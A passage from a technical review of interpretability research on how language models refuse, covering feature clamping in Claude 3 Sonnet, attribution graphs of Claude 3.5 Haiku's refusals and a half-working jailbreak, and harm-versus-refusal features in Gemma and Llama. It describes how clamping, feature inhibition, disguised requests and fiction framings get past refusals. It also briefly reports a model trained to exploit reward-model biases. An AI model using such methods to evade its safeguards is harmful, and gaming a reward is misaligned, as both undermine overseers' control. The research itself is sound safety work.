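But the self-condemnation could come from the feature itself, without any refusal mechanism. When the model calls itself deplorable and deserving of elimination, that is also hateful language. Clamping a hatred feature might produce hatred of whatever the text is about, and after several sentences of abuse from a chatbot, the chatbot is an obvious subject.

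A feature for a topic may also encourage criticism of that topic, because texts about the topic often criticise it. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for awareness of gender bias in professions at 5× and asked Claude to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without the clamp, Claude offered completions with both "she" and "he". With it, Claude used only feminine pronouns, then remarked that this showed that stereotypes influence how people think about professions. An internal conflict is not needed to explain why the reply both used and criticised a stereotype. Web discussions of racism often quote the abuse they condemn, so the hatred feature could have a similar effect.

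Claude also condemned the abuse after writing it, which isn't the same as refusing, because refusal training teaches a model not to begin. If the clamp was competing with anything, it may have been Claude's judgement of the text, which Zhao and colleagues found to be partly separate from the signal that produces refusals.

Templeton and colleagues don't report whether the feature for internal conflicts was active during the hateful output, which would have been a simple first check. A better test would track the harmfulness and refusal signals token by token. If they rise before each switch to self-condemnation and fall before each return to abuse, competition would be the likely explanation. If they stay flat, the feature's subject matter would be enough to explain the output.

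The scam email, by contrast, has no disclaimer, apology or change of direction. If the refusal signal stayed on while Claude was writing it, the signal had no visible effect on the text. Claude may have learned to resist slurs much more strongly than asking for money, or the scam clamp may have reduced the refusal signal where the hatred clamp did not. The two experiments differ in feature, strength and probably prompt, so the difference in results is hard to interpret.

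### Biological weapons and the word "cannot"

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature related to producing biological weapons, which they say could clearly play a role in harmful behaviour, but they report no experiment in which they clamped it. Their appendix lists 14 features under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, each with a short description, usually written by Claude, but gives no steering results for them. The paper is therefore not evidence that clamping a feature made Claude give advice on weapons.

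The feature's name is also uncertain. The main text calls it "Developing biological weapons", while the appendix describes it as discussion of the threat such weapons pose. The passages that activate it most explain why terrorists might use biological agents or why attacks are hard to detect, and they could come from a public-health report. The paper leaves for later work the question of which features have to be active or inactive before Claude gives advice on such weapons.

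In the appendix, Templeton and colleagues mention one other feature for dangerous content, related to "developing methamphetamine". They name it among the features that usefully steered the model in a comparison with simpler probe directions. They don't show any output or say whether Claude would otherwise have refused, so the example can't be counted as a second override.

More can be learned about refusals from an analysis of the unclamped model. When a user asks how to make methamphetamine, Claude's reply begins "I cannot". Templeton and colleagues looked for the features in the middle layer that did most to make "cannot" the word after "I". They used a quantity called attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for a word would change if a feature were turned off at one token:

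attribution of feature i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which the chosen word's score, minus a comparison score, rises as the matching entry of the residual stream increases. The comparison score can be that of another word or the average over all words. The product dᵢ · g is therefore the rate at which this difference rises as the feature's activation increases.

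Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and each extra unit raises the score of "cannot" by 0.5 relative to the comparison. The feature's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so turning it off should lower the relative score by about 2, which cuts the odds of "cannot" by a factor of about 7.

Attribution only estimates a feature's effect, because it assumes that the effect stays proportional to the feature's activation as the activation goes down to zero. Ablation measures the effect directly by clamping the feature to zero and running the rest of the network, which takes a separate run for every active feature at every token. On two test prompts where both methods were run, attribution and ablation had a correlation of about 0.81. The correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was only 0.12.

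One test prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five most important for the answer but ranked only 70th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. So even if the scam feature had been strongly active on the request for money, that would not have shown that it contributed to the refusal.

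For the methamphetamine question, the feature with the highest attribution to "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues don't link to its examples because they are unpleasant. Their appendix lists a feature for mentions of harm, including drug-related harm and credit card theft, which seems to be the same one, though they don't say so.

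As the trigger account predicts, a feature for harmful subject matter, at its natural strength, pushed the model towards the first word of a refusal. This suggests that Claude uses a broad representation of harm, covering fraud and violence as well as drugs, when it declines a particular request. The result also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding a harmfulness direction can make other models refuse harmless requests.

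However, this evidence comes from one prompt and concerns only one word, "cannot", after the model has already written "I". Templeton and colleagues don't give the size of the attribution, so the top-ranked feature could account for most of the preference for "cannot" or for a small part of it, with hundreds of others each adding a little. They validated attribution on prompts about emotions and basketball, not on refusals. They also name no comparison word, so they presumably measured "cannot" against the average of all words. Comparing it with "can" would show more directly whether the feature favours declining over helping.

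The general harm feature supported a refusal and the scam feature defeated one. These results are compatible because they involve different features and different requests, tested at very different strengths. Attribution measures the slope at the feature's natural strength. In the invented example, extending that slope to a clamp of 80 would raise the relative score by 38 and multiply the odds of "cannot" by more than 10¹⁶. The slope can't be expected to hold over that distance, and it might even reverse.

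The scam feature could behave like the one in the toy model, or it might never have supported refusal. Templeton and colleagues do not report the scam feature's attribution on the request for money, or the effect of clamping the general harm feature on the drug question. Either result, combined with the published ones, would show what one feature does on one request at both natural and extreme strengths.

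### A dictionary trained without chat data

All these results depend on which features the dictionaries contain. Templeton and colleagues call the missing chat data a superficial limitation and say they would like to include it in future. The omission may matter more for finding features related to refusal than for finding features for bridges or basketball teams, because assistants mostly refuse requests in conversations.

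A concept is much more likely to get its own feature if it occurs often in the text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept has an even chance of having a feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Around 65% of the largest dictionary's features were dead by this standard, which leaves about 12 million, so a concept would need to occur roughly once in every 12 million words to have an even chance. Claude could list all the London boroughs, for example, but the paper found features for only about 60% of them.

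Refusals by AI assistants are common in fine-tuning data but were probably uncommon in the web pages used to train the dictionary. The dictionary might have no feature for refusal, or might cover it through broader features such as those for negation or apology. No feature in the appendix is labeled as refusal. The closest is a feature for AI systems that can admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests, but its label suggests text that describes chatbots, so it may not be active when a chatbot refuses.

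The analysis of "cannot" could rank only the features in the dictionary, and the general harm feature came first among them. If Claude also has a dedicated refusal feature that is active only in conversations, that feature could matter more and still be missing from the ranking.

Some features carry over from ordinary text to conversations. The dictionaries also worked on images, although Templeton and colleagues trained them only on text. One feature, active on dialogue and the idea of assistants, responded especially reliably to Claude's chat format. When the researchers clamped it to −2× and asked Claude who it was, it answered that it was a person who was there to help. They speculate that the feature is important for representing Claude's assistant persona. Refusing is part of how that persona behaves, so the feature might also affect refusals, but the published example is a question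 about identity, not a harmful request.

The missing chat data also affects the unit of clamping, since a feature may reach a different maximum in conversations than in the dictionary's training text. The sparsity penalty distorts this unit further by making the dictionary systematically underestimate activations, which is known as shrinkage. If the dictionary underestimated the scam feature by 20%, a clamp labelled 10× would be about 8× the true maximum. That would still be far outside the normal range, but shrinkage makes clamp strengths hard to compare between features.

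Concepts also split into more features as dictionaries grow. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The scam-email feature comes from the largest dictionary, which could contain several related features. The appendix lists a phishing feature in the smallest dictionary and features for people who deceive or trick others in the largest.

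The refusal signal could also lie in the error term, which the clamp passes on to the later layers. That would favour the competitor account, because the signal would still be present while the scam feature pushed the other way. But the later layers could also respond to the clamp by cancelling the signal. A list of the features active in the middle layer would not show whether either of these happened.

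## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing a refusal from harmful-request features to the reply

The clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet compare replies with and without a clamp, so they reveal little about the steps between request and reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They followed one refusal from the words of the request to the first word of the reply. They also traced a jailbreak in which the model began to comply and then stopped.

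### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token of its reply to one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active while the model processed them, and the most likely next tokens. Its edges show how much each node raised or lowered another.

Haiku's features come from a different kind of dictionary than Sonnet's, which showed what the residual stream contained at one layer but not how the model computed it. In each layer of a transformer, the attention heads run first, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Haiku's dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, imitates the MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLPs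 to get a replacement model, whose parts they can often interpret.

The companion paper explains the method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the rate at which the target's input rises as that activation rises. Suppose a bleach feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature for dangerous mixtures, so it contributes 2. If an ammonia feature contributes 1.5 and a third feature contributes −0.5, the target's total input is 3, and the target is active if 3 is above its threshold. The contributions can be added this way because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each head reads from, and the rescaling before each layer.

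The replacement model only approximates the original. In an 18-layer research model, the version with the largest transcoder picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that left out the easiest words. The researchers therefore add error terms for each prompt they study to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of the same kind of graph that the corrected model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input. Even there, the two models may compute the same output differently.

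A full graph can have millions of edges. The default pruning settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, so group names such as "harmful request" reflect their judgement.

To check a graph, Lindsey and colleagues go back to the original model and change a group of features, either strengthening it or inhibiting it by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. They then see whether the other groups and the reply change as the graph predicts. They settled the names and groupings before measuring any effects. They give most weight to changes in the reply, because their way of intervening guarantees that some of the effects between features will agree with the graph. Inhibiting a group, like clamping a feature to a negative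 value, does more than switch it off, and could push the model away from a concept it would otherwise just not represent.

### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will write one for either product alone, but it declined this request because mixing them creates a toxic gas. No single word in the request is harmful, so the refusal depends on a small inference about the combination. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers traced the attribution graph back from that word.

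Features for the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. Those activate a group of features for harmful user requests, which also receives input from features for human-assistant conversations. The harmful-request group activates a group for declining, which activates features that promote "I" as the first word of a refusal. The boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. The graph also has a group for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features suppress. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed the model so strongly towards its stock refusal that the refusal displaces a reasonable warning.

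They then inhibited three of the groups in turn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the following replies:

| Group inhibited | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complies, but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | No immediate refusal; something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant context | An immediate warning in place of the stock refusal |

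The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the differences between these replies, as it could for a single pair like the one in the scam experiment. However, all the replies are to one request.

As the trigger account predicts, inhibiting the danger features lowered the whole chain of refusal features, and Claude wrote the advertisement. The late warning probably appeared because the researchers had inhibited the features only on the prompt, so "bleach" and "ammonia" in Claude's own reply could still activate them. Because the transcoder covers every layer, this is also a better test than turning down one feature in the middle of the network, where a refusal signal from earlier layers might survive.

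Inhibiting the group of harmful-request features removed the refusal, but the danger still shaped Haiku's reply. This shows that refusing and representing the danger are partly separate in Haiku, as Zhao and colleagues found in open models. A researcher searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize" would have counted the reply as compliance, although the user didn't get the advertisement. Getting Claude to write it would require inhibiting the features for the danger itself, at least on this prompt.

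### Did fine-tuning build the general feature?

One prompt can't show whether the harmful-request features respond to bleach in particular or to harm in general. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used the replacement model's global weights, which estimate how strongly any two features are connected regardless of the prompt.

The raw weight between two features measures how well the directions the earlier one writes match the direction the later one reads. Because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the raw weight V by a measure of how much the two features are active together:

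adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

E stands for the average over a large body of text, aᵢ is the earlier feature's activation and aⱼ is the later one's.

By this measure, features for assassination, criminals and blackmail feed a general harmful-request feature. None of the three is specific to conversations. Deeper in the network, the general feature feeds features for refusing. Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and found several dozen strongly interconnected features that consistently influenced the assistant's refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no classifier. This is compatible with the refusal direction, since removing one direction could disable a mechanism with many parts if they all depend on it.

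Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal. They describe these general features as a new abstraction that the model appears to have formed through fine-tuning.

The connections are fairly good evidence that specific features feed general ones in the finished model. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that some tiny raw weights become large after the adjustment, so the adjusted weight depends heavily on how often two features occur together. A blackmail feature and a harmful-request feature would both be active on a request for help with blackmail, even if one had little effect on the other.

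The evidence that fine-tuning made these connections is indirect. The specific features are mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining, and the general ones mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text also had very few refusal features, but, as with Sonnet's dictionaries, that text probably contains too few refusals for such features to appear, whatever their origin. The shortage is therefore consistent with fine-tuning having created the features, but also with pretraining having produced rarely used versions that fine-tuning strengthened. A feature also doesn't seem to need chat data to be general, since the general harm feature that favoured "cannot" in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary trained without any.

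Another experiment in the paper makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can attach an existing concept to the assistant. Anthropic researchers had trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same sentences without the conversation format. They think fine-tuning most likely linked the biases to the assistant, but they infer this from the finished model too. A direct test would compare the connections from the blackmail or assassination features to the general feature before and after fine-tuning.

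### A jailbreak that half worked

When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses in much the same way as it does for the bleach and ammonia request. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which lead to the harmful-request and refusal features and then to "I", the first word of the refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a prompt that disguised the dangerous subject. The model named the subject, began to give instructions, and then started the next sentence with "However, I cannot". It switched from complying to refusing without any clamped features.

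In the graph for the first word of the reply, Haiku produced the name of the subject without first representing what it was about to name. Once the name was written, features for explosives and for requesting instructions were active, but features for making a bomb were not. Two features that seemed related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had identified the subject but hadn't connected it to the user's request for instructions.

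The researchers turned up one "make a bomb" feature on the token that named the subject, to 10 times its activation later in the reply. This changed the model's most likely next word from "To" (87%), which began the instructions, to "I" (85%), which began an immediate refusal. Features for bombs in general had much less effect. Even when the researchers turned one up very strongly, the chance of "I" reached only 6%.

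Clamping this harm feature upward caused a refusal, the opposite of what happened with the scam-email feature. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. The bomb clamp covered one token, while the scam clamp covered all of them. The clamp strengths were also in different units, and 10 times a feature's activation in one reply may be well below 10 times its natural maximum. The features differ too. The "make a bomb" feature stands for wanting to do something dangerous, while the scam feature was active on scam letters and remarks about spam, so it looks more like the general bomb features. If refusal depends mostly on features for harmful requests, turning up a feature for a harmful subject wouldn't necessarily strengthen refusal. The bomb experiment can't show whether a subject feature weakens refusal, because the model was already complying without the clamp.

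### A contest inside one sentence

By the time Haiku had written "To make a bomb," the features for making a bomb were active at about 80% of their level on the direct request. In the graph for the next word, harmful-request and refusal features promote "I", which would begin a refusal, while features for requests and instructions promote the next step. "I" had only about a 5% chance, but on slight variations of the prompt the model refused at this point with high probability.

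One word later, the model still declined to give specifics in about 30% of continuations. After that, once it had started a list, it was very likely to continue until the clause or sentence ended. The graphs for the opening words of the instructions show mostly copying and simple grammatical patterns, such as a verb after "to" or a noun after "a", with no strong path towards refusal. According to the paper's diagram, refusal features were by then promoting an end to the sentence, but stopping there would have been ungrammatical.

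At the end of the sentence, the most likely next words were "However" at 59%, and "I" and "But" at 12% each. In the earlier toy model, the chance of refusal depends on the refusal score minus the compliance score. A 5% chance corresponds to a difference of about −2.9. If all three words count as starting a refusal, their combined 83% corresponds to about +1.6. The calculation is rough, because a model can also decline later in a sentence, but it gives a sense of how much the difference changed over one sentence.

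The graph suggests that features marking a new sentence combined with harmful-request features to promote "However". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting the new-sentence features to zero. When they froze the attention patterns, the model still refused, but the probability of "I" rose to 81% and that of "However" fell to 7%. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued the instructions, with a 98% probability for the next word. The new-sentence features therefore seem to help start the refusal by changing which tokens the model attends to, a part of the computation that attribution graphs leave out.

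This is the clearest case of competition between refusal and compliance observed so far in Anthropic's models. The refusal features were active while the model complied, and the model refused once the opposing pressure eased. This makes the competitor account of the scam email more plausible, because it shows that a model can comply even while its refusal features are active. Unlike in the scam email case, however, the opposing pressure came from the model's tendency to finish a sentence it had started, and the features for the harmful act supported refusing.

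The comparison also raises a difficulty for the competitor account. An email has several sentence boundaries, and Sonnet didn't switch to refusing at any of them, so a refusal signal that was still active would have had to be outweighed each time. The hatred feature at 20× is perhaps a closer match, since Claude kept switching between abuse and condemnation. If those switches came mostly at the start of sentences, the two cases might share a mechanism.

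### When a feature suppresses "can't answer"

Haiku also declines questions when it lacks the information, and Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that turns this refusal off. In a conversation, features for being unable to answer are active by default. When a question is about a famous person, features for known people and known answers inhibit these default features, and the model answers.

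The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by a little-known author, and it declined. When they turned up the known-answer features, the can't-answer features fell and the model made up an answer. Doing the reverse for a better-known researcher, to whom Haiku had credited the wrong paper, eventually made it decline. This fits the suppressor account, with the signal measured inside the model, and shows that turning up a feature can stop a refusal by lowering the signal behind it. However, these refusals were due to a lack of knowledge rather than harm, and there is no sign in the paper that a feature for a harmful subject has the same effect.

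The known-answer experiments needed strengths that were high relative to the features' ordinary activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the circuit. Turning up the features for unknown names should have made Haiku decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but the steering broke the model before it declined.

### How much the graphs leave out

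Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. They claim only that the mechanisms exist in these examples. Apart from the 200 SORRY-Bench prompts, their account of harmful requests is based on the bleach advertisement, the direct question about a bomb and one jailbreak.

The jailbreak is also a hard case for the method. The paper lists disguised language and questions about why a model did *not* do something among the things the method handles badly. With disguised language, the transcoder may lack the relevant features, and the error terms then dominate the graph. A graph also traces what made the chosen word likely and doesn't normally show features that stayed off, so explaining the missing refusal depends on the researchers' guess about which features to look at. Their experiment with the "make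 a bomb" feature supports that guess but doesn't rule out other causes. A reply written under a 10× clamp would probably be harder to trace, since the transcoder reproduces a model's activations less accurately in unusual conditions.

### Later work on where refusals form

Anthropic researchers returned to Haiku's refusals in November 2025, in results they describe as preliminary (Goel, Gurnee et al., 2025, *Circuits Updates*). They gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model mostly represented the right answer but often failed to give it.

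The failure happened in the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from that token. One feature for refusing and offering an alternative affected the queries, features for detecting harm affected the keys, and together they lowered the heads' attention to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, but turning down the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably help.

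Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm through many features across many layers, while refuse-and-redirect is concentrated enough for one change to disable it. If so, that is another reason turning down a single harm feature could leave a refusal in place. They saw a similar pattern when a user asked for help with a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. Because a fraud request is close to the scam email, the same feature would be a natural one to measure when a scam feature is clamped.

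The base model, before fine-tuning, scored 100% with or without the harmful statement, which shows that training after pretraining produced the withholding. The earlier paper lacked this before-and-after comparison, but the comparison covers only behaviour. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training also created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

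Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so a refusal can form at more points than in an ordinary chat model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open reasoning models using methods other than attribution graphs. When they fixed the chain of thought, the models varied much less between refusing and complying, so the written reasoning helps to cause the decision. In models distilled from others (trained to imitate their output), small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine whether the model refused. They write that a chat model that doesn't reason this way has to decide before the first token of its reply. Haiku's jailbreak is an exception, since the refusal came a sentence into the reply. An experiment like the scam clamp on a reasoning model would have to record whether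 the clamp was on during the reasoning, the answer or both.

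## Gemma and Llama: separating features for harm from features for refusal

The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that features for harm feed features for refusing. But they cover few prompts, and outside researchers can't repeat the work because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are open models with public dictionaries. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on many more requests, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B).

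They report that both models represent harm and refusal with separate sets of features, and that the harm features drive the refusal features. If so, the trigger account holds for at least some harm features in ordinary chat models. However, the search started from the refusal direction, which limited the kinds of features it could find.

### Sorting features by how many harms they cover

Public dictionaries include a short machine-written description of each feature, but these descriptions don't reliably show what the feature does. Yeo and colleagues therefore sorted features by which requests they mattered for.

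They took seven categories of harmful request that the models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. For each category, they collected the features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. From these, they kept the few with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply began with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. They estimated this effect with a method closely related to the attribution Templeton and colleagues used.

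Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues classed these as refusal features, reasoning that whatever makes a model decline should be the same for every category, and classed the rest as harm features. The descriptions fit fairly well, since several of the shared features have to do with caution or approval.

To check the labels, they suppressed one set of features at a time and used a separate classifier to judge whether the model then complied with the harmful request. Suppressing the shared features produced harmful replies much more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even for the category the specific features came from. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had very little effect.

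That last result is hard to interpret because the researchers held one set of features at its original values while suppressing the other, to isolate each set's effect. If harm features affect the reply only through the refusal features, holding the refusal features fixed blocks that effect, so suppressing the harm features should do nothing. It should also do nothing if the harm features are irrelevant. The harm features had more effect in Gemma, so they must affect its replies partly by a path that bypasses the refusal features.

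The sorting rule also measures how general a feature is, which isn't the same as whether it is about refusing. A feature for harmful requests of every kind, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would appear in all seven sets and be labelled a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues found that several categories shared some of the harm features, and that these often concerned violence, legal terminology or consequences. They suggest there may be more steps between harm and refusal, such as harm leading to legality, then to consequences, then to refusal. It isn't obvious whether a feature for legal consequences should count as a harm feature or a refusal feature. The sorting also depends on the choice of categories, because adding an eighth could remove features from the refusal set but not add any.

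*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates features shared across refusal categories from category-specific ones. It reads the features at a single position, where the model commits to a response, which should pick up fewer features that only respond to words in the request.

### Suppressing the harm features

The main causal test asks whether the refusal features depend on the harm features. Yeo and colleagues measured the activity of the refusal features on a harmful request, suppressed the harm features, and measured again. Their suppression rate is the share of activity lost:

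suppression rate = (A − A′) / A

Here A is the refusal features' activity without the intervention and A′ is their activity with it. A rate of 0.48 means the refusal features lost 48% of their activity. The researchers measured activity on the fixed markers at the end of the prompt, where the refusal features are most active. This location fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. For comparison, the researchers suppressed randomly chosen features, 100 times as many as in the harm set. They also recorded how much the probability of "I" as the first word fell.

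| Model | Features suppressed | Refusal-feature activity lost | Fall in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

These figures are averages over all seven categories and cover two models from different companies. They agree with what Lindsey and colleagues saw when they inhibited the danger features in Haiku.

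About half of the refusal features' activity remained. The small harm sets probably missed some of the features that contribute to refusal, a possibility Yeo and colleagues acknowledge. Redundancy is another likely reason. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that some features involved in refusal become active only after researchers suppress earlier ones.

Gemma and Llama lost similar shares of refusal-feature activity, but the probability of "I" fell about twice as far in Gemma. This again suggests that some of Gemma's harm features affect the reply without going through the listed refusal features. But the probability of "I" is only a rough measure of refusal, since an answer can also begin with "I".

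The random features are a weaker control than one would expect from their number. The researchers suppressed features by multiplying their activations, which has no effect on a feature that is already off, so suppressing many of the random ones would have changed nothing. The harm features, by contrast, had been chosen because they mattered on these requests.

The harm features also resemble the refusal direction, because the researchers selected them for being close to it. Their average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the refusal features. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Pushing the residual stream down by 30 along a harm feature's direction therefore immediately lowers the refusal signal by about 5.7, compared with about 0.6 for a random feature. The refusal features are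 also close to the refusal direction, so their activations would fall somewhat too. So some of the measured suppression may come from this overlap, and not from the model turning a harm signal into a refusal signal. Random features with the same similarity to the refusal direction would have been a better control.

Overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because a similarity of 0.19 is small and Lindsey and colleagues found the same order of events by another method. But the figures of 0.48 and 0.51 probably overstate how much of the refusal is computed from the harm features.

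General damage to the models doesn't explain the results well either. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the combined feature set, Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62.2% to 60.1%, while Llama's rose from 83.7% to 84.2%. On multiple-choice science questions, Gemma lost 0.8 points and Llama lost 4.1. These losses are small compared with the drop in general ability that O'Brien and colleagues saw when they turned up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Turning the features up also made both models refuse harmless requests, as expected if the features trigger refusal.

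### What jailbreaks change

Suppressing a feature is artificial, so Yeo and colleagues also studied prompts that get past a model's refusals without any intervention. They used harmful requests rephrased to look innocent, and both models complied with about 70% of them. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the requests to make the harmful purpose explicit again, and compared the features' activity on the two versions.

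| Model | Outcome of the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Model complied | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemma | Model refused | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama | Model complied | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama | Model refused | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each figure is the fall from the explicit version to the disguised one, as a share of the activity on the explicit version.

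In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as much when the disguise worked as when it failed. If the jailbreaks worked only by strengthening a competing signal, these features would have stayed active and been outweighed. The results fit better with jailbreaks that remove the trigger for refusal or directly suppress the refusal signal.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected examples. They analysed only pairs in which the model had refused the explicit version, and the models refused only 38% (Gemma) and 42% (Llama) of the rewritten requests. Each successful disguise therefore pairs a refusal with a compliant reply, so any feature that tracks refusing would differ between the two. When a disguise failed, the model refused both versions, so a small difference is expected. The table shows that the refusal features follow the model's behaviour, while the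 evidence that they cause it comes from suppressing them.

Rewriting can also change what the user is asking for. One disguised prompt asked for a way to generate several TikTok profiles and extract videos for data analysis, while the rewritten version asked for numerous accounts and for harvesting videos without authorisation. The refusal features were 91% less active on the disguised version, but a person might also be more willing to help with it. In such cases, the model may be responding reasonably to a milder request.

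Llama's harm features fell by only 0.10 when a disguise succeeded, while its refusal features fell by 0.40. The drop in harm features seems too small to account for the drop in refusal features. The disguise may have lowered refusal without acting through harm, as Zhao and colleagues found for some other jailbreaks, or it may have acted through harm features that the search missed. Llama's refusal features still kept about 60% of their activity on average while the model complied, so something could have been competing with them at that reduced level.

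In Gemma, the harm features fell by 0.49. Yeo and colleagues suggest this happened because a disguise often replaces the harmful verb, and dictionary features tend to respond to particular words. They also found that the large differences came mainly from the markers at the end of the prompt, which contain no verbs. They take this to mean that Gemma's harm features may influence refusal directly. It could equally mean that the sorting rule put some of Gemma's refusal features in the harm set.

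Yeo and colleagues avoided some of the problems with rewriting by leaving the harmful request unchanged and adding a suffix that framed it as fiction or satire. The refusal features lost 72% of their activity in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused most of the loss, and suppressing the harm features after that word reduced refusal activity only a little more. The researchers conclude that the word affected the refusal features much as suppressing the harm features does. But by then there was less refusal activity left to suppress, so the small further drop doesn't show that the two work through the same mechanism.

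The researchers also trained classifiers on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on disguised requests that the model had complied with. A classifier using only the refusal features correctly classified 85% of Gemma's disguised requests, and 66% of Llama's, as ones the model would not refuse. A classifier using Llama's whole activation scored 3%, because it labelled almost all of the requests harmful. A random baseline scored 1% on the same requests, so the classifier may have labelled nearly any request harmful, and its low score does not show that Llama still represented the harm while complying.

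### A scam feature that causes refusals

Yeo and colleagues mostly turned features down. Lee, Breck and Arditi had already gone the other way, in a short project on the same Gemma model. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) looks for features early in the network that would raise the refusal signal later on. Its ranking formula is

sensitivity of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R

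R is the refusal signal at the last token of the prompt, dᵢ is again the feature's direction, and the gradient ∇R is the direction in which a small change to the earlier activation raises R fastest. Templeton and colleagues' attribution multiplies a similar product by the feature's activation, so an inactive feature scores zero. Lee, Breck and Arditi leave the activation out, so their ranking can also identify inactive features that would push the model towards refusing if activated.

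They wrote three harmless requests that Gemma answered without refusing. The first was for a strategy for hugging a person, the second was about a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and the third was about how to get a client to transfer money as payment for a service. For each request, they turned up highly ranked features, mostly to their natural maximum, and only on the prompt tokens.

Gemma then refused, and the reasons it gave matched the feature. With a feature for sexual content turned up, it declined the hugging request on the grounds that it wouldn't generate sexually explicit material. With an infectious-disease feature, it cited "a potentially dangerous pathogen". With a scam feature, it responded to the question about the client by refusing to explain how to scam people.

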